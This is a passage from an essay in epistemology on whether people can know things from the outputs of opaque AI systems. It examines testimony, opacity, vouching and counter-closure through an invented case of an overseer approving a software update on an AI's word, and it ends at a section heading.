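# Knowledge from the word of opaque AI systems, and extended evidentialism

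## The question, with the terms and the example used to examine it

People now believe many things because an AI system has stated them, often without being able to follow how the system reached its conclusions. Whether such beliefs can amount to knowledge is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what supports it. Epistemologists have argued for centuries about believing what other people say, but only more recently about believing machines. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether humans are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs, whether they can claim to know things that way and, if they can, where the justification comes from. The last question is hard to answer when people cannot follow the system's reasoning.

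In an invented example, an AI system reads a software update of 500,000 lines and states, "this update contains no security fault." A security fault is a flaw that an attacker could use to break in or to take data out. The overseer, the person responsible for judging, approving or correcting what the system says or does, must approve or reject the update. She cannot read it, because one pass at five seconds a line, day and night, would take her 29 days, and she would learn little from it. She also cannot follow how the system reached its conclusion. She has only the system's say-so, meaning the bare fact that it has stated a conclusion, and whatever she already knows about the system.

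Can she come to know that the update has no security fault by accepting that sentence? If she can, what is her knowledge based on?

### Four things she might have

If the overseer believes the statement and the update is clean, she has a true belief, but that isn't enough for knowledge. Her belief would also be true if she held it because the release fell on her birthday. A statement can be true without anyone establishing that it is. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at, which may still have landed heads. Believing a statement means having settled the question of whether it is true. An overseer who puts the chance of a clean update at 90%, and approves it because the deadline worries her more than the risk, may be acting sensibly, but she doesn't believe outright that the update is clean.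 She can therefore have good reason to approve the update without knowing that it is clean.

A justified belief has adequate support. Suppose that independent teams have checked hundreds of the system's earlier statements about updates and found nearly all of them right. Such independently checked results on past questions make up the system's track record, and when she has a good track record to rely on, she seems justified in believing the next statement. Beisbart makes the same judgment about AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Given its record, he holds, people are justified in believing that its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. She can be justified without having argued for the belief, just as people are justified in believing that five plus five equals ten, though hardly anyone has ever tried to justify it. A justified belief can still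 be false, and the system's statement about this update might be one of its rare errors.

Nobody can know what is false. Knowledge also requires more than justified true belief, as Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, though textbooks often start with that definition. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know that. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

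The overseer could end up in Smith's position. Suppose a storage mix-up feeds the system last month's version of the code. The system finds nothing wrong and states that the update contains no security fault. This month's version happens to have no fault either. Her belief is true, and the track record behind it is as good as ever, but she has been lucky in a way that seems incompatible with knowing.

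No account of what must be added to justified true belief to make it knowledge has won wide acceptance. One early idea was that knowledge must not be inferred from a falsehood, as Smith's belief was. But a man who sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field arguably infers nothing, and if a real dog is lying out of sight in the field, he too is right by luck. A more popular idea is that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it or, less formally, if she could not easily have been wrong. "Nearby" is vague, and which beliefs count as safe depends on how it is interpreted.

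Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) apply a version of safety to medical AI in *The epistemic cost of opacity*. They consider a doctor who relies, in a high-stakes case, on a system whose workings he cannot follow, though he has evidence that it functions reliably. They argue that his beliefs could still easily be false relative to his own perspective, so when they are true he is lucky and does not know. If the argument works, it also counts against the overseer's having knowledge. But it assumes that knowledge requires safety, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher Juan Comesaña describes a Halloween party whose host will move it if Judy, who is giving the guests directions, sees a man called Michael. One guest very nearly comes dressed as Michael but doesn't, and Judy gives him correct directions. Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have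 been misled.

Finally, the overseer might understand why the claim is true. She would grasp, say, that the update rejects malformed input before it reaches the password store, and that there is no other route to the store. Such understanding has its own value for oversight, but knowledge doesn't require it. Most people know that aspirin relieves headaches without understanding why, and someone can know that an update is safe in the same way. Understanding why the update is safe also differs from understanding why the system stated that it is. An engineer might trace every step of the system's working and find that it relied on the update's release notes. She would then understand why the system made the statement, but not why the update is safe.

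### Opaque to whom?

Systems like the one in the example are usually called "opaque", and most discussions of opacity start from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which perform so many calculations so quickly that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce them.

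Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning. Developers choose a system's general design and learning procedure, but the learning sets the parameters, the numerical values that determine how the system responds to an input. Developers can usually look up these values, but this doesn't help much because the values interact in complicated ways and because what explains an output may be a larger pattern that no single value captures. Zednik also takes "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity to mean impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools can reduce essential opacity, though some systems may stay opaque whatever the tools.

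The weak spot in the definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know quite a lot about each of them, so the simulation no longer looks opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is unclear why each one would be relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

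For the overseer's purposes, a simpler solution is to tie relevance to the truth of the output. A system is opaque to a person if she does not know how it gets from input to output in the respects that bear on whether the output is true. The overseer can ignore the individual multiplications, but she would need to know whether the system followed each input through the login code or only compared the update's text with the text of past updates that turned out to be safe.

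On any of these definitions, a system is opaque *to someone*. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when only the users don't know how the output came about. For example, a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided", but the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. When the experts cannot explain the output either, Müller calls the opacity standard or "black box" opacity. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, seem to be opaque in this second way. According to Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to such a model's output in real time, and it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

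If the system is opaque only to the overseer, she can ask an engineer who has followed its working, and she is then relying on a human expert, as people do every day. The harder version of the example, and the one worth worrying about, is a system that is opaque to everyone, because then she has nobody to ask.

### Evidence, and what can go wrong with it

Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as observations, data or other known facts. In the example, the 500,000 lines are evidence about whether the update has a security fault, and probably the best there is. The overseer may have them on her own laptop, but she does not possess that evidence. To possess evidence is to stand in a relation to it that lets it count in favour of what one believes, such as being aware of it or knowing it. Having a file on a disk is not such a relation. She does possess some other evidence,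 because she has read the system's sentence and may know the system's track record.

Possession matters because evidentialism holds that the evidence a person possesses determines what she is justified in believing. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, its best-known defenders, hold that a person's evidence depends only on her internal mental states. On their view, two overseers with the same mental states are equally justified, even if one is dealing with an excellent system and the other with a poor one. Reliabilists instead hold that a belief is justified when the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs, and whether a process does that can depend on facts the believer is unaware of.

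Having good evidence for a belief isn't enough if a person holds the belief for some other reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ingrid overlooks excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but comes to believe it anyway because a black cat crosses the street. She doesn't base her belief on the good evidence she has. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the evidence because of which someone holds it. An overseer is in the same position if they have the track record on file but ignore it and believe the statement because it appeared next to a green tick.

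Statements have a basis too. The system may have stated that the update is clean because of what is in the code or because the release notes contain the words "minor fixes only", and the sentence on the screen would be the same in either case.

A defeater is a piece of information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. If the overseer hears that attackers have broken into a machine that was running the new update, she has a reason to think the statement false. If she instead finds a log showing that the system stopped reading at line 420,000, the log undermines her reason for thinking that the update has no fault, without giving her a reason to think that it has one. A defeater can itself be defeated. If it turns out that the log was faulty and the system did read the whole update, her justification is restored.

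### Taking someone's word for it

Testimony is a statement offered as true, which a hearer may believe because the speaker stated it. Whether an AI system's output qualifies is disputed. If it does, or comes close enough, the old dispute about human testimony can help the overseer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the three main positions in that dispute: reductionism, non-reductionism and hybrids of the two.

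Reductionists, in a tradition that goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think that the speaker's testimony is reliable. These reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony, and she must have no undefeated defeater. The global version of the view requires reasons to trust testimony in general. That is a lot to ask, since checking what most people say about history or medicine means relying on yet more people. It also overlooks how reliability varies by subject, since a friend may be an excellent source on his own taste in music and a terrible one on politics. The local version requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. For the overseer, then, a system's fine record at summarising meetings would count for little, and a record at finding security faults would count for a lot. The vendor's brochure is itself testimony, so it can't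 supply the reasons she needs. Strictly speaking, neither can the audit report, unless she has some independent reason to trust the auditors.

Critics object that even the local version is too strict. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable, and a traveller in a strange city seems justified in believing a passer-by who says the hotel is three blocks away.

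Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, take such cases at face value. They hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says without positive reasons, unless she has an undefeated defeater. Some add that she must watch for defeaters. The standard objection is that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be silly to believe it immediately.

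An overseer who installed the system this morning and knows nothing about it is in much the same position as the reader of that notebook. Reid's grounds for trust won't help her much either. He thought that humans are disposed, perhaps by God or by nature, to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. A trained system gets its dispositions from somewhere else, so anyone who wants to extend the presumption to machines needs a further argument. The dispute matters mainly when the system is new or nobody has checked it on that kind of question, because both sides will let her believe the statement if she knows the system has a strong track record.

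Hybrid views try to keep what is attractive in both. On one such view, the hearer needs enough positive reasons that her trust is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. The hearer's justification then depends partly on the speaker's reliability, which she may never observe.

The overseer's knowledge, if she has any, could rest on her own evidence about the system, such as its track record and what she knows of how its developers built and tested it. It could rest on the system's reliability, meaning that its statements about updates tend to be true, whether or not she has evidence that they do. Or it could rest partly on evidence that the system has and she cannot access. This last view has no established name and is called "extended evidentialism" here.

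## Whether an AI system's output is testimony

Most philosophers who have written about machines and testimony would say that the sentence on the overseer's screen, "this update contains no security fault", only looks like testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, collects their reasons, most of which fit into one short argument. To testify is to assert something, and a speaker asserts something only if they intend to convey it or are answerable for its truth. AI systems intend nothing and nobody can hold them to account, so they don't testify.

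### Intending to tell

Diaries are a problem for the claim that a testifier must intend to tell somebody something. Sylvia Plath did not write hers for the public, yet people who read them after her death can learn about her life from them. Jennifer Lackey, who uses this example, therefore counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information by it, or if others can reasonably take it to convey the information. The overseer can reasonably take the system's sentence to convey that the update is clean, so the sentence seems to qualify. But Lackey doesn't draw that conclusion. As Freiman points out, she also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. The diary example is compatible with this view, because Plath was a person even if she wrote for no audience.

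Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes Billy Wheeler's proposal to test for the ability to deceive or withhold information as the situation requires, instead of testing for intention. Wheeler thinks that some machines pass, but Iizuka doubted that the ordinary chatbots of the time did. Oddly, under this test an overseer's system would become a testifier by becoming able to deceive her.

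Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that AI systems have no intentions but grants that nobody can be certain of this. Functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays, may have to allow that some present or future systems have intentions. If some do, Bell says, philosophers could simply count those systems among the speakers they already recognise.

### Standing behind what one says

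Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend the responsibility premise more fully in *The Testimony Gap*. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting is a kind of action. A speaker commits herself to what she asserts, to whatever follows from it, and to giving reasons if someone challenges her. If she claims that an object is pure copper, she must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. She must also act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and fleeing. The child has said the words without understanding what they commit a speaker to.

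Sparrow and Flenady then argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything, because talk of remorse or punishment makes no sense for something without an expressive face and body. They admit that this reason is controversial, but any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support their argument equally well. If asserting means taking on responsibility, and machines can't take it on, then machines don't assert. They call the result the "testimony gap", echoing the "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine causes harm and no human had enough control over it to be fairly blamed. They say a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless some human vouches for it.

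That last claim is too strong, as Brandom's own example shows. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is in view, because the two reliably go together, as a photocell's response does with light. But the parrot asserts nothing, so the listener has no claim of the parrot's to take over and reason from. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, and they accept that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis. She is then responsible for those beliefs herself. So the overseer without a voucher may still have evidence, even though no one else answers for the sentence.

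Moral responsibility is also a doubtful requirement. A five-year-old who says that her grandmother has fallen on the stairs has surely asserted something, and the adults should believe her, though few people would call her a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady might reply that adults bring her into the practice of answering for what she says by correcting her mistakes. But developers correct AI systems too, and to explain why that correction doesn't count, Sparrow and Flenady would have to rely on the part of their argument about remorse and punishment, which they call controversial.

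They also remark that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, which they think bears on whether it can have the concept "red" at all. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so engineers may be able to build the link between words and action, though responsibility is harder to build.

Their account of vouching is more useful to the overseer. A voucher need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that she has observed it over time and found it reliable, and that her peers regard her judgment as sound. But she remains responsible for relying on it. If the overseer approves the update, attackers get in, and she explains that the system had classified it as clean, she has offered an excuse rather than a justification, which would have to include her reasons for relying on the system. Vouching also risks unfairness, because a company can name her as the responsible person when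 she had no means of checking the system and never agreed to vouch for it.

### Trust between accountable people

Many philosophers add that a hearer must be able to trust a testifier, not just rely on her. Annette Baier distinguished the two by saying that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on something, such as a shelf, can only be disappointed.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI causes trouble for science on this point. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, so each must trust the others to be honest and careful. Koskinen calls this the "necessary trust view" and accepts it. Ordinary instruments are compatible with this view because somebody understands them. A biologist who can't explain her microscope trusts the people who built it. But when a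 system is opaque to everyone, no one knows enough to take full, informed responsibility for it, including for value judgments such as how many false alarms a fault detector should raise in order to miss fewer faults. Training may settle that trade-off in a way that nobody chose.

More testing doesn't solve Koskinen's problem, because tests can show that a system is reliable but don't supply an accountable person who understands it. Koskinen also considers treating the human and the system as a single "extended" agent, with the human answering for both. On one version of that idea, the human must be able to notice when something goes wrong. In Koskinen's example, any scientist would catch an image classifier labeling a seagull a toaster, but would miss subtler errors. Likewise, the overseer would notice a garbled report but not a fault the system had missed.

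Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much. Much AI-based science can use simple, transparent models, which often perform as well as opaque ones. Where it can't, Peters says, "taking responsibility" for a system might mean fully understanding how it works inside, or it might mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do the second with an opaque system, and Peters thinks this is all the necessary trust view needs. Parents answer for the damage their three-year-old does even though they don't understand his brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters adds that Koskinen's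 standard would let developers use opacity as an excuse.

The example of the child doesn't show much, because a father who pays for a broken window doesn't thereby vouch for his son's account of who broke it. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her response, which Peters (2024) quotes in a second reply in *Living with Uncertainty*. She says developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility". She also holds that scientists can make public everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion, and that current tools for explaining AI outputs don't do this.

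Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accuracy. Colleagues accept this, though nobody can be sure that nothing else influenced her. Explanation tools can likewise highlight the features that seem to have driven an output, and developers can mask those features to see whether the system's performance drops. Peters does not think accuracy alone is enough. He says developers must also have experts verify the system, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring and controlling it, and provide explanations that are faithful enough to how it works. He admits that current explanation methods may need much improvement, and suggests that trust comes in degrees.

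Peters has the stronger argument about opacity itself. If the opacity of human minds doesn't rule out trusting people, opacity alone can't rule out trusting machines. But the radiologist can point to plaques, and other doctors can look at them. If the overseer's system had reported a fault at line 212,340, an engineer could check that line. But it reported no fault, so there is no particular line to check. The system could list the checks it ran, but that list would be more of its own output. Public reasons for believing the report are therefore hard to find, and the case for believing it rests mostly on the system's track record.

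### What else the output might be

People learn the temperature by reading a thermometer, though the thermometer doesn't testify to it. On Ernest Sosa's account of such beliefs, the instrument must in fact be reliable, and the user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so. She may have seen it give good results, or heard from others that it does. People need such a ground to trust their instruments, but not to trust their senses. If the overseer treats the system's sentence as an instrument reading, the track record gives her the ground she needs, but she has no such ground when she first installs the system.

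Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that conversational AI doesn't fit the category of instruments. Instruments give signs, such as a needle or a green light, and theories of instruments examine the device and the user's perception rather than what a sentence says. This is not very convincing, since a thermometer with a loudspeaker could say "twenty-six degrees" and nobody would need a new theory of knowledge to use it. A better objection is that a thermometer has one scale, so its past readings plainly bear on the next one, whereas a language model produces sentences about anything. The overseer can only decide which of the model's past sentences belong in the same record as the current one by looking at what they say.

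Freiman rejects the category of testimony too, because on the accepted view testimony requires a human speaker. He also denies that the output is the joint testimony of the people who wrote the training data, since they never intended to testify and, in the overseer's case, none of them had seen the update. He therefore proposes a middle category, "technology-based beliefs", in which the source is non-human, as with an instrument, but the content is in natural language, as with testimony.

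Freiman later developed the idea under the name "AI-testimony", building on the notion of "quasi-testimony" that he and Boaz Miller had introduced. On his definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if four conditions hold: the output states a claim or lets her infer one, an AI system generates and delivers it without direct human involvement, she experiences it much as she would a human's testimony, and the claim is true. The overseer's case meets the first three conditions, and the fourth if the update is clean. But the storage mix-up case also meets all four, and she doesn't have knowledge in that case. The definition identifies a kind of output but doesn't specify when someone may believe it. Iizuka had already made this complaint about technology-based beliefs.

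Bell adds that Freiman's definition draws its boundaries in the wrong place. He imagines a student who gets several essays from language models, picks one and hands it in, and a professor who spots the fraud but still learns something from the essay. Freiman's definition may exclude the essay because a human selected it. The same could happen with the update. A colleague might run the system five times and forward the only report that found nothing. The overseer would badly need to know about that selection, and a theory of AI outputs should address it.

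### Sorting by the hearer, or by analogy

Iizuka sorts beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. A recipient who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who works out something else from it regards the source as an instrument. For example, a man who keeps his clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes that it is about 1:45. He needs the clock's reading to vary with the time in a constant way, but not to be correct. People can also treat human speakers as instruments. In a well-known anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares and concluded that it was time to sell.

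On Iizuka's scheme, the same output can be an instrument reading for one person and testimony for another. Suppose the overseer has learnt that the system regularly misses faults in code copied from outside suppliers. When it reports no fault, she believes only that the code written in-house is clean, so the output is an instrument reading for her. A colleague who doesn't know about the weakness believes that all the code is clean, as the system reported, so for him the output is testimony.

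For beliefs at face value, Iizuka looks to the system's reliability and to the hearer's ability to filter out falsehoods. Let *a* be the chance that an output is true, and *b* the chance that the hearer judges correctly whether it is, so that she believes it if it seems true and otherwise ignores it. The chance that a belief she forms is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, the formula gives about 93%, so a good filter can make up for a mediocre source. But the overseer can't read the code, so she has little basis for filtering the system's output. If she can do no better than chance, *b* is 50% and the formula gives 60%, the same as the system's own reliability. Iizuka's model is encouraging for people who ask about things they partly understand, but it gives her little help.

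Bell proposes that we stop inventing categories and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, much as scientists use a model to study something else. He argues that the inference is sound when the human and the system share observable features, those features account for the property in question in the human case, and no known difference undermines the comparison. If two human experts disagreed about the update, the overseer would compare their records and look for bias. Records and bias bear on who is likely to be right, and they are relevant for the same reason when two AI systems disagree.

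Bell's main illustration comes from Amber Ross, who adapts conditions for deferring to human experts. The minimum conditions for deferring to an opaque system include that no human or transparent model has done the task at that scale, that transparent models can't practically do it, and that nobody can explain the system in the time available. The overseer may well meet all of these. But these conditions are only necessary, so meeting them doesn't show that the system deserves deference.

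The analogy fails where the human case depends on something the system lacks. Bell lists sincerity among the differences, and he concedes that his method offers little direct help with questions about a system's internal make-up. So his method alone can't extend Reid's presumption in favour of speakers to machines.

### The developer as the one who vouches

It is hard to treat the developer as the real speaker, because she has never seen this update and has said nothing about it. Philosophers often treat trust in a machine as indirect trust in the people behind it, and Sparrow and Flenady name designers and manufacturers among those who might vouch. The developer may have said that the system's reports of this kind are nearly always right, but that is ordinary human testimony about the system, and the overseer must combine it with the output to reach a conclusion about the update. If the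 vendor says only that outputs may contain errors and that customers should check them, nobody has vouched even for the general accuracy of such reports.

### What depends on the answer

If the output is not testimony, the people involved share responsibility for it. The developer is responsible for what she claimed about the system, and the overseer for relying on it. Large systems have many contributors, which can make it hard to say who was at fault, and Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

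If an AI system's output is not testimony, the overseer may also lose any default right to believe it. Non-reductionists grant that right for testimony but not for gauge readings, and on Sosa's account a user needs grounds for relying on an instrument. The loss matters mainly before the system has a good track record.

The overseer can still gain knowledge from her system's output even if it isn't testimony. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but she holds that discovering the voice is automatic doesn't deprive a traveller of her basis for believing it. If the overseer's system doesn't testify, her knowledge can't be explained as something passed on by a speaker who already knows, but she may know in some other way.

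## Whether the system itself must know what it says

If the system's output does count as testimony, the overseer faces another obstacle. Many philosophers accept a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates as follows: a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. This speaker-knowledge requirement belongs to the transmission view, on which a hearer who learns from testimony acquires the speaker's own knowledge or justification, so the speaker must already have it.

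Knowing that an update is clean ordinarily involves believing it. So if AI systems have no beliefs, they know nothing, and the requirement implies that nobody learns anything from their testimony. Even if the system's track record were perfect, the overseer couldn't learn from its testimony that the update is clean.

Defenders of the requirement often compare testimony with memory, but the comparison gives the requirement little support. They argue that a man can't know today, purely from memory, where he parked last night if he didn't know it last night. Lackey, however, thinks memory can produce new knowledge, and it isn't hard to construct a case. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour's car outside his house at noon, just after a friend has told her, wrongly, that someone has left an identical car in the street. She doesn't know that the car she saw was his. When the friend admits the mistake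 a year later, the woman comes to know, from memory, that his car was there at noon. The admission removed a defeater, but her evidence about the car dates from the year before.

The overseer could credit the system with beliefs after all. Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Yunlong Cao argues the opposite. Cao reasons that experts can in principle verify any computer program by examining its steps, so the steps best explain its output and leave nothing for beliefs to explain. This seems too quick, because a complete account of someone's neurons might also explain everything she says, and it wouldn't follow that she believes nothing. The question remains open, so we should also consider what the overseer could learn from a system that has no beliefs.

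### Three speakers who don't know

Lackey argues against the requirement with cases in which hearers seem to learn from speakers who lack knowledge. In the best-known case, Stella is a creationist who teaches fourth grade. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her commitments prevent her from believing them. In a biology lesson she still tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. They seem to know it as a result, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

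A defender can reply that the knowledge came from further back. Biologists knew, they told the textbook writers, and Stella merely passed it on. Lackey answers that a creationist could have written the textbook too, but that only moves the knowledge back another step, to the biologists. The defender's reply requires a weaker "first-link" principle, on which only the first speaker in a chain of testimony must know. Baggio distinguishes this principle from the full requirement in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*. The reply works well for Stella's case, but it gives up the original requirement, since it admits that her pupils learn from a speaker who doesn't know.

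The weaker principle leaves room for testimonial knowledge from some AI systems. A chatbot that correctly repeats what pharmacologists have found about aspirin is in Stella's position. Ted Mark, in another UC Irvine abstract, treats language models as reporters of what an expert would say. On his account, a person is justified in believing a claim from a model's output if an authority on the subject asserts it, the model reliably reports the assertion, and the person justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter. The model itself needn't believe anything. In the overseer's case, though, no expert has said that the update is clean. Her system is the first link in the chain, so if it knows nothing, both principles rule out testimonial knowledge for her.

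Lackey's consistent liar is closer to her situation. Because of brain damage, Bertha regularly mistakes one kind of animal for another, and she also lies about what she thinks she saw. When she sees a deer on the path, she believes it is a horse, then lies and says it was a deer. A neighbour who knows none of this believes her. Bertha doesn't know there was a deer, since she believes it was a horse, yet her statements about animals are highly reliable because her lies cancel out her mistakes.

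The defender can't place the knowledge earlier in the chain, because nobody further back knew about the deer. Denying that a lie is testimony doesn't look promising either, since a lie is a statement offered as true, and it deceives people precisely because they take it as testimony. Her better option is to deny that the neighbour knows. He wrongly assumes that Bertha is telling him what she believes, and he is right only because one fault corrects another. His case resembles that of Smith and the ten coins, except that Smith was right by coincidence, whereas Bertha's faults cancel nearly every time. Whether he knows therefore depends on whether a stable connection between statement and fact is enough, or whether a hearer must also be right about why the speaker is reliable. A determined defender can keep her view, but she must then deny knowledge to a hearer whose source is almost never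 wrong.

The third case concerns justification. Persia's eye doctor, who is usually right, tells her that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours, but her vision is unaffected. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. According to Lackey, the warning is an undefeated defeater, so Persia isn't justified and doesn't know that there was a badger. Fred has never heard of the warning and has good reasons to trust her, so he does know.

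Knowledge would be very scarce if Fred failed to know just because he would give up his belief on hearing about the drops. There is misleading evidence against many things people believe, and they mostly never come across it. The defender does better to say that Persia knew about the badger all along because her eyes were working, even though she was unreasonable to trust them. A reliabilist may be able to accept that. An evidentialist will find it harder, because the doctor's warning is part of Persia's evidence and she has no evidence against it. So the case against the requirement is strongest for people who already think that justification depends on evidence.

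Lackey also denies that a speaker's knowledge is enough to give the hearer knowledge. In Lackey's example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. But Quinn would have believed him even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying, so he doesn't know that Kevin is moving. An overseer is in Quinn's position if she would go on approving updates even after the logs showed that the system had read none of them. She couldn't gain knowledge from the system's statements even if the system knew everything it stated.

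### Counter-closure

If the system's output isn't testimony, a requirement on testimony doesn't apply to it, so the threat has to come from a more general principle. Counter-closure principles, which hold roughly that knowledge drawn from a source requires knowledge in the source, are general enough. They are named after closure principles, on which someone who knows a premise and competently infers a conclusion from it also knows the conclusion. On counter-closure, someone who knows a conclusion, and believes it solely because she competently inferred it from a premise, must have known the premise. Baggio sets out this principle beside its counterpart for testimony, which is the speaker-knowledge requirement restricted to hearers who believe solely on the speaker's word. Both rest on the idea that inference and testimony transmit knowledge but never create it.

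The idea has well-known counterexamples, at least for inference. In one from Ted Warfield, a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 and infers that he isn't late. It is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

Baggio explains why this man is better off than someone who infers that a classmate owns a Ford from the false belief that Nogot does, when the real owner is Havit. If the man learned that it wasn't exactly 2:58, he could fall back on "it is about 2:58", which is true and supports the same conclusion. If the other person learned that Nogot owned no Ford, he would have nothing to fall back on. The overseer's premises can fail in both ways. Suppose the system reports that it checked 500,000 lines and found no fault, and she infers that the update is clean. If it checked 499,998 lines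 and the other two were blank, the corrected report would still support her conclusion. The corrected report wouldn't support it if the system had checked last month's version, as in the storage mix-up.

A defender might object that the man was entitled to the approximate premise from the start, and that his knowledge depended on that premise. Baggio replies that when the watch is right, the man reasons from the exact time, and that the watch being a minute fast can't change how he reasons. This is a fair point about what he is thinking, but it doesn't show which of his reasons makes his belief knowledge. The watch case is also a limited guide to testimony, because the man had good evidence and his own premise was only slightly off, whereas the worry about AI is that the source has no knowledge at all.

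For that, Baggio uses an invented medical system, HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors form beliefs about Tom's condition solely from these outputs and later confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that the case has the same structure as Stella's, so if her pupils gain knowledge, the doctors do too. In both cases, the audience learns from a competent source that conveys reliable information without having the relevant belief.

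One objection is that the doctors learned of Tom's condition from the antibody test. Baggio answers that the system alone gave them a basic grasp of it before the result came back, and that without the system they would probably never have ordered the test. But a suggestion can lead to a discovery without itself giving knowledge, and before the result the doctors seem to have had only a good hypothesis. Baggio's other example, the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, is more persuasive. It predicted structures that people couldn't in practice have worked out, so the knowledge didn't come from a person who already had it.

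Baggio also considers the reply that machines don't testify, and answers it by comparing them to hearts. A heart follows no rules and nobody blames it, but doctors can still ask whether it pumps blood, and whether it does so reliably and in the normal way. In the same sense, people can judge whether an AI system is "testifying well". But they can ask the same questions about a thermometer. If being open to these questions is enough to count as testifying, thermometers testify too, and the category no longer distinguishes speakers from measuring instruments.

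Thermometers are a stronger objection to counter-closure, though. People learn the temperature from them every day, even though thermometers don't know anything. A version of the principle that covers every source rules this out, so it must be false. A version that covers only testimony is more plausible, but it doesn't apply to any output that isn't testimony.

Even the narrower principle may not apply to an overseer who knows the system's track record, because it covers only someone who believes *solely* on the speaker's word, and she believes partly because of the record. Baggio notes that reductionists can say this about all testimony, since on their view a hearer always relies on background beliefs about the speaker. He suggests that defenders of the principle could stretch "solely" to allow such beliefs. But the principle would then imply that she can't know the update is clean, however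 many of the system's earlier reports independent teams have confirmed. That is hard to accept when the same kind of record is enough for someone to know the temperature from a thermometer.

### Four models of learning from AI

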